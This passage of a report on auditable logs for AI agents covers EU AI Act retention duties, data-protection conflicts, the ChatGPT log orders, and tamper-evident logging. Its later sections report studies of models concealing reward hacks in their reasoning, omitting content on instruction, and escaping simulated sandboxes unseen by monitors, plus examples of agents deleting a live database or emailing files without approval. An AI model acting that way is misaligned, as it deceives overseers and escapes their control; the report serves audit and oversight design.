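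In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, the independent researcher Oleg Solozobov (2026) makes the same point about thresholds with the reverse case. A payment scores 0.72, below the review threshold of 0.75, so it passes, but it later turns out to be fraudulent. To find out whether the model or the threshold was at fault, a reviewer needs the score, the threshold, the rule that combined them and the reasons for setting the threshold there. A reviewer could not tell from a log that recorded only "passed". Solozobov also notes that such a record shows the data the system received, which may differ from the data it should have received. For example, the loan log proves that the bureau reported an unpaid bill, but not that the applicant owed the money.

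Post-market monitoring can also miss wrongful refusals. If the bank wrongly grants a loan, missed payments eventually reveal the mistake, but an applicant who is wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay. Unless the applicant complains, the refusal looks just like a correct one in the records. Solozobov makes this point about automated decisions that people have no accessible way to appeal. Even the fuller log would not show how often the bank wrongly refuses loans. To find out, the bank would need to sample refused applications and check them against the original sources.

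The fuller log carries a privacy risk because it contains income, debts and a suspicion of fraud, and every extra copy of such data creates another opportunity for a leak. The international draft allows providers to limit log content for privacy reasons, and the sample follows that approach by referring to the payslip without copying it. Privacy is a good reason to restrict who can read the log but a poor one for leaving out the fraud score, since the bank has already used the score against the applicant.

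It is unclear how much of the second log the law requires. The version numbers, the two outside replies and the deciding rule seem necessary for a system with this purpose, because without them the bank could not recognise the most obvious ways its agent might harm someone. The written reasoning and the times in tenths of a second are probably optional. Neither log is tamper-evident, and Article 12 does not mention alterations.

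### Decisions spread across several agents

The investigator can use the fuller log to identify the fraud agent, but the fraud firm holds the evidence behind the warning. Its agent may in turn have consulted an address database or a third company's agent.

Solozobov argues that this problem involves more than missing entries, because ordinary decision logs assume a single bounded event in which a model or rule processes data and produces a decision. When an agent divides a task among other agents, which may delegate parts of it again, the decision emerges from the whole chain, and there may be no single point at which anyone could record it. The evidence is scattered, and responsibility becomes unclear because no single agent made the decision. A log of each agent's actions would show what the agent did, but often not who or what authorised it.

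Solozobov rates how readily different kinds of systems produce six types of evidence: the context of a decision, its logic, the boundary between one outcome and another, indicators of its quality, any overrides, and its timing. Without extra logging tools, systems that follow fixed rules produce five of the six, systems that combine rules with machine learning produce three, conventional machine learning with human review produces one, and networks of agents produce none.

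The zero looks worse than it is, partly because the ratings come from Solozobov's analysis of how such systems work, not from tests on real ones. They also give full credit only for evidence that a system produces by construction. For networks of agents, context and timing count as partly available, since engineers can add tools to collect them. The ratings for boundaries and overrides are more serious, because Solozobov considers these unrecoverable even with added tools. The ratings for logic and quality are also more serious, because these remain hidden inside the models.

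The argument also covers only networks in which a coordinating agent breaks up a goal and delegates the parts freely. Solozobov excludes agents with fixed patterns of delegation, which may have only some of these problems. The loan agent seems closer to that group, because it always consults the same bureau and the same fraud agent, and an explicit rule turns the fraud score into a refusal. Its decision has a clear boundary even though the evidence is split. The argument would apply more strongly if the loan agent could choose its own advisers for each application and decide how to weigh their answers.

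The usual answer is to use shared identifiers so that investigators can read several logs as one. In the sample, the bank's request to the fraud agent carries the number F-3307. If the fraud firm stores that number with its own entries, an investigator can find the matching run among thousands. If the firm's agent then queries an address database, it can attach a new number and list F-3307 as the parent. Repeating this at each step produces a tree of which agent asked which other agent for what. The tree also helps put events in order when the companies' clocks are out of sync, because a reply cannot come before its request.

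The ISO/IEC draft supports this approach. It requires logging functions that let someone trace connections between events and entries where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. It also lists decisions handed over between AI systems as a possible source of log data. Solozobov likewise calls for a format that captures the graph of delegations, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They differ mainly on what the linked records would explain. The records can establish the sequence of events, the data exchanged and often the point where an error entered, but not why a model gave one adviser's answer more weight than another's.

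The sequence would probably be enough to explain the loan refusal. If the fraud firm's entries under F-3307 showed that its agent compared the applicant's current address with one from 2025, the investigator would have a likely explanation for the false alarm without understanding either model's internal workings.

Linking works best when one company runs all the agents. The coding agent's provider, for example, could give every sub-agent an identifier and store the entries in one place. Between companies, linking works only if each one records the exchange, stores the same identifier and still has the entry when someone asks for it. Where Article 12 does not cover the fraud agent, the bank would have to require the fraud firm by contract to keep that record.

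## How long logs are kept and who holds them

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. When several companies contribute to one decision, these duties may not cover all the records.

### The six-month minimum

Article 19, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 19*, requires providers to keep their systems' automatic logs for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers almost the same duty. Neither article sets a maximum period or a starting point. The natural reading is that each entry must be kept for six months from the moment the system writes it. A retention setting of 180 days would be slightly too short, because six calendar months last at least 181 days.

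Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to a guide to the Act by the software vendor Flux Point Studios. If a company releases a hiring tool in January 2028, an authority could still read in 2037 how the company meant the tool to rank applicants, although every log entry from the first year could have been deleted by July 2029. A practical reason for the difference is that the technical file contains little about individuals, whereas logs grow with every use and may describe everyone the system has assessed.

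The Act doesn't explain which period suits which purpose. The hiring tool's provider could argue that six months is enough, because the tool's purpose is fulfilled once the employer fills the vacancy. An authority could reply that the logs also serve post-market monitoring, and that bias against a small group might show only after a year of applications. The authority's argument seems stronger, and the time limit for discrimination claims would be a sensible benchmark, but the Act doesn't mention any benchmark. According to VDE, the draft international standard on logging calls for long-term storage only of logs that companies need for regulatory or legal purposes, so the provider still has to work out what the Act requires.

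Other laws can also change the period. Financial institutions such as the bank must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires, often for years. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* advises companies to follow the longer period wherever another legal requirement applies. That advice works for banking law but is less convincing for data protection law. Both articles single out data protection law as a source of exceptions, and it mostly limits how long companies may keep personal data. It could therefore arguably justify keeping some logs for less than six months.

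### Which logs are under a company's control

The Act does not define "control". If control meant physical possession, a company could avoid the duty by renting storage from a cloud firm. A better test seems to be whether the company can retrieve the logs and decide when to delete them. By that test, the bank controls the loan agent's log wherever the bank stores it.

The bank built the loan agent itself, so it has both duties. If it had bought the agent from a software vendor, control of the logs would depend on who hosted it. If the agent ran on the bank's servers, the bank would normally control the logs, and the vendor might never see them. If the vendor hosted the agent, the vendor would control the logs, and the bank might see only a dashboard. Article 16, as reproduced in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires providers to keep the technical documentation in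 all cases but logs only "when under their control".

For the refusal of 14 March 2028, the records would be split roughly as follows.

| Record | Holder | Duty to keep it under Articles 19 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The loan agent's log | The bank, or a vendor that hosts the agent | Yes |
| The model maker's copy of the model's inputs and outputs | The model's maker | Probably none |
| The data behind the fraud warning | The fraud firm | None, if its agent is not high-risk |
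| The bureau's entry as it stood that day | The credit bureau | None merely for supplying data |

The model's maker is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan agent, so neither article applies to it. Its records could still matter. For example, if it gave the bank only a summary of the model's written reasoning, it might hold the only copy of the full text. Model makers often keep such data only briefly. The software developer Willison reports in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI used to keep outputs from its API for 30 days. An API is an interface that lets other companies' software use a model. Some business customers also have agreements under which the model's maker stores nothing.

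Each company may also argue that another controls a record. News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI over copyright, say in a court motion that OpenAI has denied having "possession, custody, or control" of its business customers' ChatGPT logs. That may accurately describe OpenAI's contracts, but if a customer can't retrieve the logs either, a rule that applies only to whoever controls them may not bind anyone.

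In the case of the deleted database, the coding agent is not high-risk, so these articles would allow both the software company and the retailer to delete the transcript the next day, regardless of who controls it.

### A complaint nine months after the refusal

Suppose the applicant learns in December that the fraud agent probably used an old address, and complains to the bank.

| Date | Event |
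|---|---|
| January 2028 | The bank puts the loan agent into service, and the ten years for technical documentation begin |
| 14 March 2028 | The agent refuses the application. The fraud firm may delete its records at any time from now on |
| 13 April 2028 | The model's maker deletes its copy, if it keeps data for 30 days |
| 14 September 2028 | The Act's six-month minimum for the log ends |
| 14 December 2028 | The applicant complains |
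| January 2038 | The ten years for technical documentation end |

The bank probably still has its own log, because it must keep the log with its financial records. An investigator can use it to trace the refusal to the fraud warning. But the entries showing which addresses the fraud agent compared may be gone, and the fraud firm may have broken no rule by deleting them. The applicant can still prove where they lived in March. That proof may be enough to overturn the refusal, but it would not show why the fraud agent was wrong or how many other people it wrongly flagged.

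A rejected job applicant could be worse off. If six months was an appropriate period for the hiring tool, the employer and the provider could both have deleted the log in September. The technical documentation, the rejection letter and perhaps some overall statistics would remain.

An earlier complaint might not save the log, because Articles 19 and 26 do not require a company to stop routine deletion when it receives a complaint, although other laws may. The bank's contract with the fraud firm could set the same retention period for both companies and suspend deletion when the bank reports a dispute. Companies should also be able to show that they follow their retention periods. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of log retention among the evidence that smaller deployers are likely to lack.

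### The conflict with data protection law

Three rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, limit what companies may put in a log, including the loan log, and how long they may keep it. A company may use only the personal data that its purpose requires (data minimisation), and may keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also ask a company to erase their data.

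The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it is legally required to keep, and the AI Act requires the bank to keep the logs for the first six months. After that, the bank would need another justification, such as banking law, a system purpose that calls for longer retention, or the need to defend a legal claim.

The bigger difficulty is that the bank can rely on the legal obligation only for data that the obligation covers. Article 12 leaves the log's contents largely open, so the bank may have to justify each field. This is easy to do for the fraud score but harder for a second copy of the payslip. The bank is therefore limited in how far it can protect itself by recording more than it needs.

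The fraud firm, by contrast, cannot use the AI Act to refuse erasure if the Act does not require it to keep logs. It may have other grounds for refusing, such as preventing fraud or defending claims, but otherwise it must eventually delete the data. Data protection law is therefore most likely to lead to deletion where the AI Act does not require logs to be kept.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's board of data protection authorities (EDPB) and the data protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPS) confirmed that the board was writing guidelines with the Commission on how the two laws fit together. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a first draft could come soon and that the authorities could adopt the final version by the end of the year. Until the guidelines are final, companies have to reconcile the two laws themselves, and they can use three main techniques.

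The first is to use pseudonyms. The bank replaces the applicant's name with a code and stores the key separately, where only a few people can access it. An investigator can still find the right entries after a complaint. Flux Point Studios recommends using pseudonyms and advises companies to log no more than Article 12's three purposes require. However, the data remains personal because the bank can reverse the step. An employer and an address may also identify someone even without a name.

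A log can also store a hash in place of the content. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and even a small change to the file gives a different code. The bank could log a hash of the payslip and later use it to confirm that the payslip in the loan file is the one the agent read. But nobody can rebuild a document from its hash, so if the bank stored only a hash of the fraud agent's reply and the fraud firm deleted the original, an investigator couldn't recover the reply. Hashes also protect simple values poorly. Someone could compute the hash of every plausible monthly income and see which one matches, unless the bank mixed in a secret random value before hashing.

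The bank can also sort its log into classes with different retention periods. It might keep the versions, scores and deciding rule for several years under a pseudonym, the applicant's income and address until the deadline for complaints, and the written reasoning for six months. This seems the most useful of the three techniques, because it keeps the evidence that explains a decision and removes the most intrusive details sooner. But the bank has to choose the classes before it knows what a dispute will be about.

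### The ChatGPT preservation and production orders

A US copyright case shows that a court doesn't need an AI law to make a company keep AI logs and let outsiders inspect them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later joined. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces the text for users. ChatGPT's logs could show how often this happens.

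On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered temporary chats, API outputs and conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this invaded the privacy of people uninvolved in the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives 26 September 2025 as the end of the obligation, so it lasted about four and a half months.

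The parties had agreed to narrow the chat-preservation order. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, probably because data protection law is stricter there. TechRound reports that OpenAI also preserved data linked to more than 90 websites the publishers had flagged.

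The parties also disputed how many conversations the publishers could inspect. The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excluded temporary, deleted and business chats.

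OpenAI then proposed searching the sample and handing over only conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected this and ordered the company to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than in an earlier wiretap case, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. Users may disagree, since someone who asks a chatbot about an illness probably doesn't expect a newspaper's lawyers to read the question. But the publishers had to work under a confidentiality order, and OpenAI says its access controls restricted copying and printing.

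OpenAI delivered the first version in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) described them as older than OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected text.

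In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it destroyed almost all its API logs and deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the lawsuit began. They also say that after the May order it lost more than a million of the 20 million selected conversations and replaced them with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. Substitutions on this scale could make the sample less representative. The publishers also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs, although it already had search tools and 78 million conversations without identifying details. They say OpenAI has no documentation explaining every field in the logs.

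An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI in a high-stakes* (2026), and MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) covers the company's formal reply in August. The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion by late November 2026. It could penalise OpenAI or tell the jury to assume that the missing logs were unfavourable to the company. It probably cannot recover the logs, because OpenAI has said the deletions are irreversible, according to the publishers.

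## What makes a log auditable

By the time the applicant complains in December, the bank has had nine months to edit its log of the refusal, and an investigator needs a way to tell whether it did. Even an unedited log may have gaps, or entries that nobody outside the bank can explain. A log is auditable only if an outsider can check four properties.

| Property | Meaning | How the loan log could fail |
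|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them | The bank changes a fraud score after the complaint |
| Completeness | No entry is missing | The agent also asked a second fraud service, but the log omits the query |
| Attribution | The log shows who or what wrote each entry and authorised each action | An entry reads "approved" without showing whether a person or a program approved |
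| Interpretability | A reviewer can answer the legal question from the entries | The log gives the reason as "R-18", and no document explains the code |

A log can have any of these properties without the others. Sellers and engineers often confuse them because "tamper-evident" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a broad definition, under which a reader can detect changes, deletions and gaps, and each entry includes an identity, a decision point and a time. This report uses the narrow sense, which means only that a reader can detect later changes to the record.

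An agent's actions are unusually hard to attribute because the person who asked for a task, the model that chose an action and the program that held the password may all be different. If the coding agent logs in with the account of the retailer's administrator, the deletion of the database will appear in the server's log as the administrator's action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. In a review of 89 sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

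### Hash chains

Hashes, the short codes that can reveal a change to a payslip, can also protect a whole sequence of entries. In a hash chain, software computes each hash from the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_{i-1} is the previous hash, || means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a system that uses this formula with SHA-256, a common function with 32-byte hashes.

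The principle can be checked by hand with a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry as a number, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0. Suppose the loan agent refused another applicant with a fraud score of 0.71, although the bank's rule allows refusals only at 0.75 or above. After a complaint, an employee changes the score to 0.78 to make the mistaken refusal look correct.

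| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unpaid bill of €240 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 2. Fraud score of 0.71, changed to 0.78 | 71 | 751 | 78 | 758 |
| 3. Repayment score of 0.64 | 64 | 321 | 64 | 370 |
| 4. Decision (0 = refused, 1 = granted) | 0 | 247 | 0 | 590 |

If the employee changes only the score, a reviewer who recomputes the chain gets 758 for entry 2 instead of the recorded 751. If the employee corrects that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the reviewer gets 370 instead of 321. To hide the change, the employee has to replace every later hash as well. With the toy function, someone could also search for a different entry that gives the same three digits, but SHA-256 makes that search impractical.

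Replacing all the later hashes is easy, however, because the formula contains no secret. The new chain of 240, 758, 370 and 590 is just as consistent as the old one, so a reviewer who receives only the finished log cannot tell whether it is the original. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents that write genetic sequences, acknowledges that its own log's chain reveals accidental damage and changes by people without special access, but not a rewrite by whoever controls both the log and the program that checks it.

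Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If the employee removes entry 4, the remaining three still form a valid chain that ends in 321, with no sign that a fourth existed.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The usual remedy is to give the latest hash to someone the operator does not control. If the bank had sent 247 to its supervisor on the day of the refusal, neither the rewritten chain ending in 590 nor the shortened one would match it. The supervisor would need to store only the hash and nothing about the applicant. A real hash takes up 32 bytes however long the log is.

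Whoever holds the log's hash has to be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept under the operator's control can show tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. If the operator is a bank, sending the hash to its compliance department would guard against tampering by a rogue employee, but not by the bank's management.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several places to lodge a hash of an agent's log, including a timestamping service, a transparency log (a register whose consistency others can check) and a public blockchain. It favours the blockchain for disputes between organisations, because the parties need not agree beforehand on whom to trust. It adds that the other two may be cheaper and simpler where the parties already accept a common auditor. The bank has a financial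 supervisor, so a blockchain would probably add little. It could be more useful to two companies in different countries that share no regulator.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices.

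Timing matters more, because a lodged hash protects only the entries written before it. If an agent writes one entry a second and the company lodges a hash every 100 entries, the company can still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of entries. In the logs Shaw exported, several hundred of the newest entries sometimes had no signed checkpoint yet. A company can also delay lodging a hash on purpose after an accident, so the outsider has to notice when an expected hash doesn't arrive.

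### Merkle trees

A chain is awkward for proving that one particular entry belongs to a log, because the reviewer has to recompute every later link up to the lodged hash. A Merkle tree shortens the proof. Software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries:

- H_12 = H(H_1 || H_2)
- H_34 = H(H_3 || H_4)
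- root = H(H_12 || H_34)

To prove entry 2 is in the log, the bank supplies the entry with H_1 and H_34. The reviewer computes H_2 from the entry, combines it with H_1 to get H_12, combines that with H_34, and compares the result with the root the outsider holds. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 2^20 entries (about 1.05 million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Recomputing a chain of that length from the start would take more than a million steps.

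Short proofs also help privacy, because an applicant could confirm that the bank's log contains their own refusal without reading anyone else's. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry has its own encryption key, so a company can show an auditor just three entries out of a thousand. This protection depends on cooperation, though, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every entry in it.

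Hashes can also ease the conflict between keeping logs and deleting personal data. Deleting an old entry would normally break a chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a service that authorises agents' actions, avoids this by computing the chain from a hash of the content and the decision. When the retention period ends, the service wipes the encrypted content, and the chain can still be verified. The bank could then prove that it made a decision at a certain time without keeping a record of the applicant's income. It is less certain that such a deletion satisfies the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose system erases data by destroying keys, say this depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining data can be linked to someone.

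The researchers edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final entry. Adding Merkle trees caught them all. Neither method caught a fork, in which the operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people, but comparison with the anchored roots did. The full system needed a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. These figures come from single runs on synthetic data, and catching a deletion at the end of a real log would still require a copy kept elsewhere.

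### Signatures by a component the agent cannot reach

A digital signature helps identify the author of a log entry, which a hash does not do because anyone can compute one. The author signs the entry with a private key, and others use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this entry.

The signing key has to be out of the agent's reach. If the coding agent can run commands on the machine that stores the key, it may be able to sign anything. This risk is practical, since an incident in July 2026 involved falsified records. In the *aiAuthZ* design, a service on a separate machine decides whether to allow each tool call and writes the log, and the agent's machine holds no keys.

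This separates the log from the agent but not from the company, which owns both machines and could sign a rewritten log. Giving signed receipts to other parties makes rewriting the log harder. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that returns a receipt for each decision, stating whether the record has reached permanent storage. Someone who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record. If the bank had sent a receipt with the refusal letter, it could not have removed the entry unnoticed.

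According to Beshane, the signature proves that a trusted key signed a statement, but not that the model or the bank's lending rule ran as the statement describes. The reviewer also has to get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could supply a false log with a matching key.

Signing an entry does not prove that anyone authorised the action either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm whose policy lets an agent email documents outside the firm only if a person has approved the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation under a user's name, but the separate server that issues approvals had no approval for that recipient and file, so the email broke the policy. The same reasoning could apply to the coding agent. If the retailer clicked "yes" when asked whether to remove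 old test data, that click would not authorise a command naming the live database.

### False and missing entries

All of these techniques protect what someone has already written. If the entry was false from the start, they preserve the falsehood.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness. A harness is the software that runs an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the log. In 14 runs, the researchers made aider leave a model reply out of the log, and in 14 others they made it insert a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

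Logs can also lose entries when nobody is trying to deceive. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, its logs looked orderly but left out tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent had rejected some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

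Careful reading is a poor safeguard against altered records. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. The alterations were deliberately subtle, so clumsier ones would presumably be easier to spot.

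A second record worked much better. The researchers recorded what passed between the harness and the model in a ledger kept outside the harness, then compared it with the harness's own log. An item only in the ledger suggested an omission from the log, and an item only in the log suggested an invention. On one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It caught 109 of 115 altered records from another set.

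The experiments used coding tasks in a sandbox that the researchers controlled. A company that runs both recorders could falsify both, but the model's maker may already keep an independent record. In one set of runs, the maker's stored copies matched the ledger byte for byte. An auditor could therefore check the bank's log of the loan agent against the maker's copy, unless the maker has deleted it after 30 days.

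Few products offer anything comparable. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software itself. They used an AI model for the review, but a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave the remaining framework only partial credit.

### When a log cannot support a claim

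Zhao proves that cryptography alone cannot solve the problem of missing entries. The proof concerns claims about all of an agent's actions in some period, such as "the coding agent deleted no live data in March without approval". The records can support such a claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

Suppose an auditor reads only the software company's log, which lists two deletions, both approved. The log would look the same whether those were the only deletions or the agent also deleted a third database without approval and the log omitted it. The auditor must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signing the log, chaining it or lodging its hashes does not solve this, because an entry that nobody wrote is missing from the signed version too.

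Contradicting the claim takes less evidence than supporting it. An auditor can contradict it with proof of one deletion and a complete, independent record of approvals that has no approval for that deletion. Supporting it requires an independent record that would have shown any unapproved deletion. The log on the retailer's database server might be such a record, because every command has to pass through the server and the software company does not write the log. But if the agent had administrator rights on the server, it might have been able to alter the log too.

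The proofs assume that the outside record is accurate, and that the company being audited may omit actions but never invents them. The fabricated sentences in Dai and colleagues' study show that the second assumption can fail. Dropping it would not help the company support its claim, because the auditor would have to consider even more possible histories. It could weaken a finding of contradiction that relied on the company's own entries, although companies seldom invent evidence against themselves. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits, and the worked example uses constructed records.

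The claim "we log everything" is too vague to check. Zhao proposes that a company first specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

### Keeping the log complete when systems fail

Crashes can remove evidence too. A system that answers first and saves the record a moment later is fast, but a crash in between loses the record of something that has already happened.

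Shaw tested a service called Oathpost, which approves or refuses each of an agent's tool calls and saves its decision before answering. Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure, including a crashed database and full storage, five times each, and added five runs without failures, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. A separate program compared the log with what each client had been told and found that the log contained every decision the clients had received. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed records before saving them safely. Crashes then erased seven decisions over five runs, but every hash chain still verified.

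In the test, the service also recorded 287 decisions whose answers never arrived, and another 4,548 answers came after the client's two-second deadline. An entry such as "deletion allowed" therefore does not prove that the deletion took place. Someone investigating the retailer's loss would also need the database's reply to the deletion command.

Saving each record before answering slows a system down. On a laptop, Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer before delays became too long. In Beshane's benchmark, signed records held only in temporary memory took a median of 0.14 milliseconds each. Waiting for permanent storage took 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,200 requests a second to about 240. The loan agent takes almost seven seconds to assess an application and writes nine entries, so saving each entry to permanent storage at Beshane's rate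 would add roughly 0.14 seconds. The delay would be a much bigger problem for a busy payment system, which might have to save records in batches.

Shaw assumes that every action goes through the service. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise do not try to guarantee that the log is complete, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. They suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove which code it is running, but they have not built this.

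### Answering the legal question

A complete, unaltered log may still be insufficient for a legal finding. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for yes-or-no questions about particular events. The record must classify the events in the legally relevant way and contain the relationship between them on which the answer depends.

Janssen's main example involves two agents at one firm. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about a takeover, and agent B is allowed to message the firm's traders. A plain log shows that A read a file and B sent a message, both with permission. The legal question is whether confidential information reached the traders. To answer it, a reviewer has to know that the file was confidential, that the recipients were traders, and that B's message drew on what A had read.

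A lawyer might ask whether a person could have stopped the agent from refusing the loan. The bank's log records that no staff member reviewed the decision, but an employee may still have had the authority and time to intervene. The log would need to show who could have overridden the agent at that moment and how long they had to do so.

The test's obvious weakness is that it is almost true by definition, since nobody can derive an answer from the record alone if the answer depends on a fact the record omits. Investigators also rarely use a log alone, and could look up the employee's authority in the bank's staff rules or the agent's technical documentation. The test seems most useful as a checklist for designers, particularly for facts that change quickly, such as whether a permission was still valid at 10:02.

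Janssen says the criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a well-labelled record can still be false. The criterion also excludes questions about patterns across many decisions, such as whether the agent treats an ethnic group unfairly. Janssen plans to give three groups of experts increasingly detailed records of the same cases and compare their answers, but the July 2026 version of the paper reports no results.

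### Whether written reasoning is reliable evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Recent tests suggest treating this text as a lead to check rather than as an explanation of what the models did.

The clearest figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning,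 mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

A reader of those transcripts would have concluded that the model was improving while it was getting worse. The result comes from one small run, so it can't be used to estimate how often a commercial model conceals a shortcut. But even before the pressure took effect, the model failed to mention about one hack in nine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in December 2026 that newer models are also harder to follow. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a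 strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model can therefore do a lot of thinking that no transcript records.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures for ordinary use.

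Records of actions alone have limits as well. In another AISI test, a monitor given only models' actions had to detect their attempts to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. An investigator has an advantage over such a monitor because they already know that something went wrong and can study the log for weeks.

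Written reasoning therefore seems worth keeping but unsafe to rely on. If the coding agent wrote that the live database looked like an old test copy, an investigator could check whether anything the agent had read supported that impression. But the investigator could conclude nothing from the absence of any written reasoning about the choice. The loan refusal is easier to investigate because a fixed rule turned the fraud score into a refusal, and the investigator can check that rule without trusting the model's account.

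Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log. They argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model's maker may forbid customers to log it. These arguments better support restricting access to the reasoning than discarding it immediately.

### Whether the AI Act demands any of the four properties

Article 12 does not mention tamper-evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues also read it as requiring automatic records without prescribing any cryptographic protection. Anyone arguing that the Act still requires such protection has to rely on the purpose of the logging duty or on other provisions.

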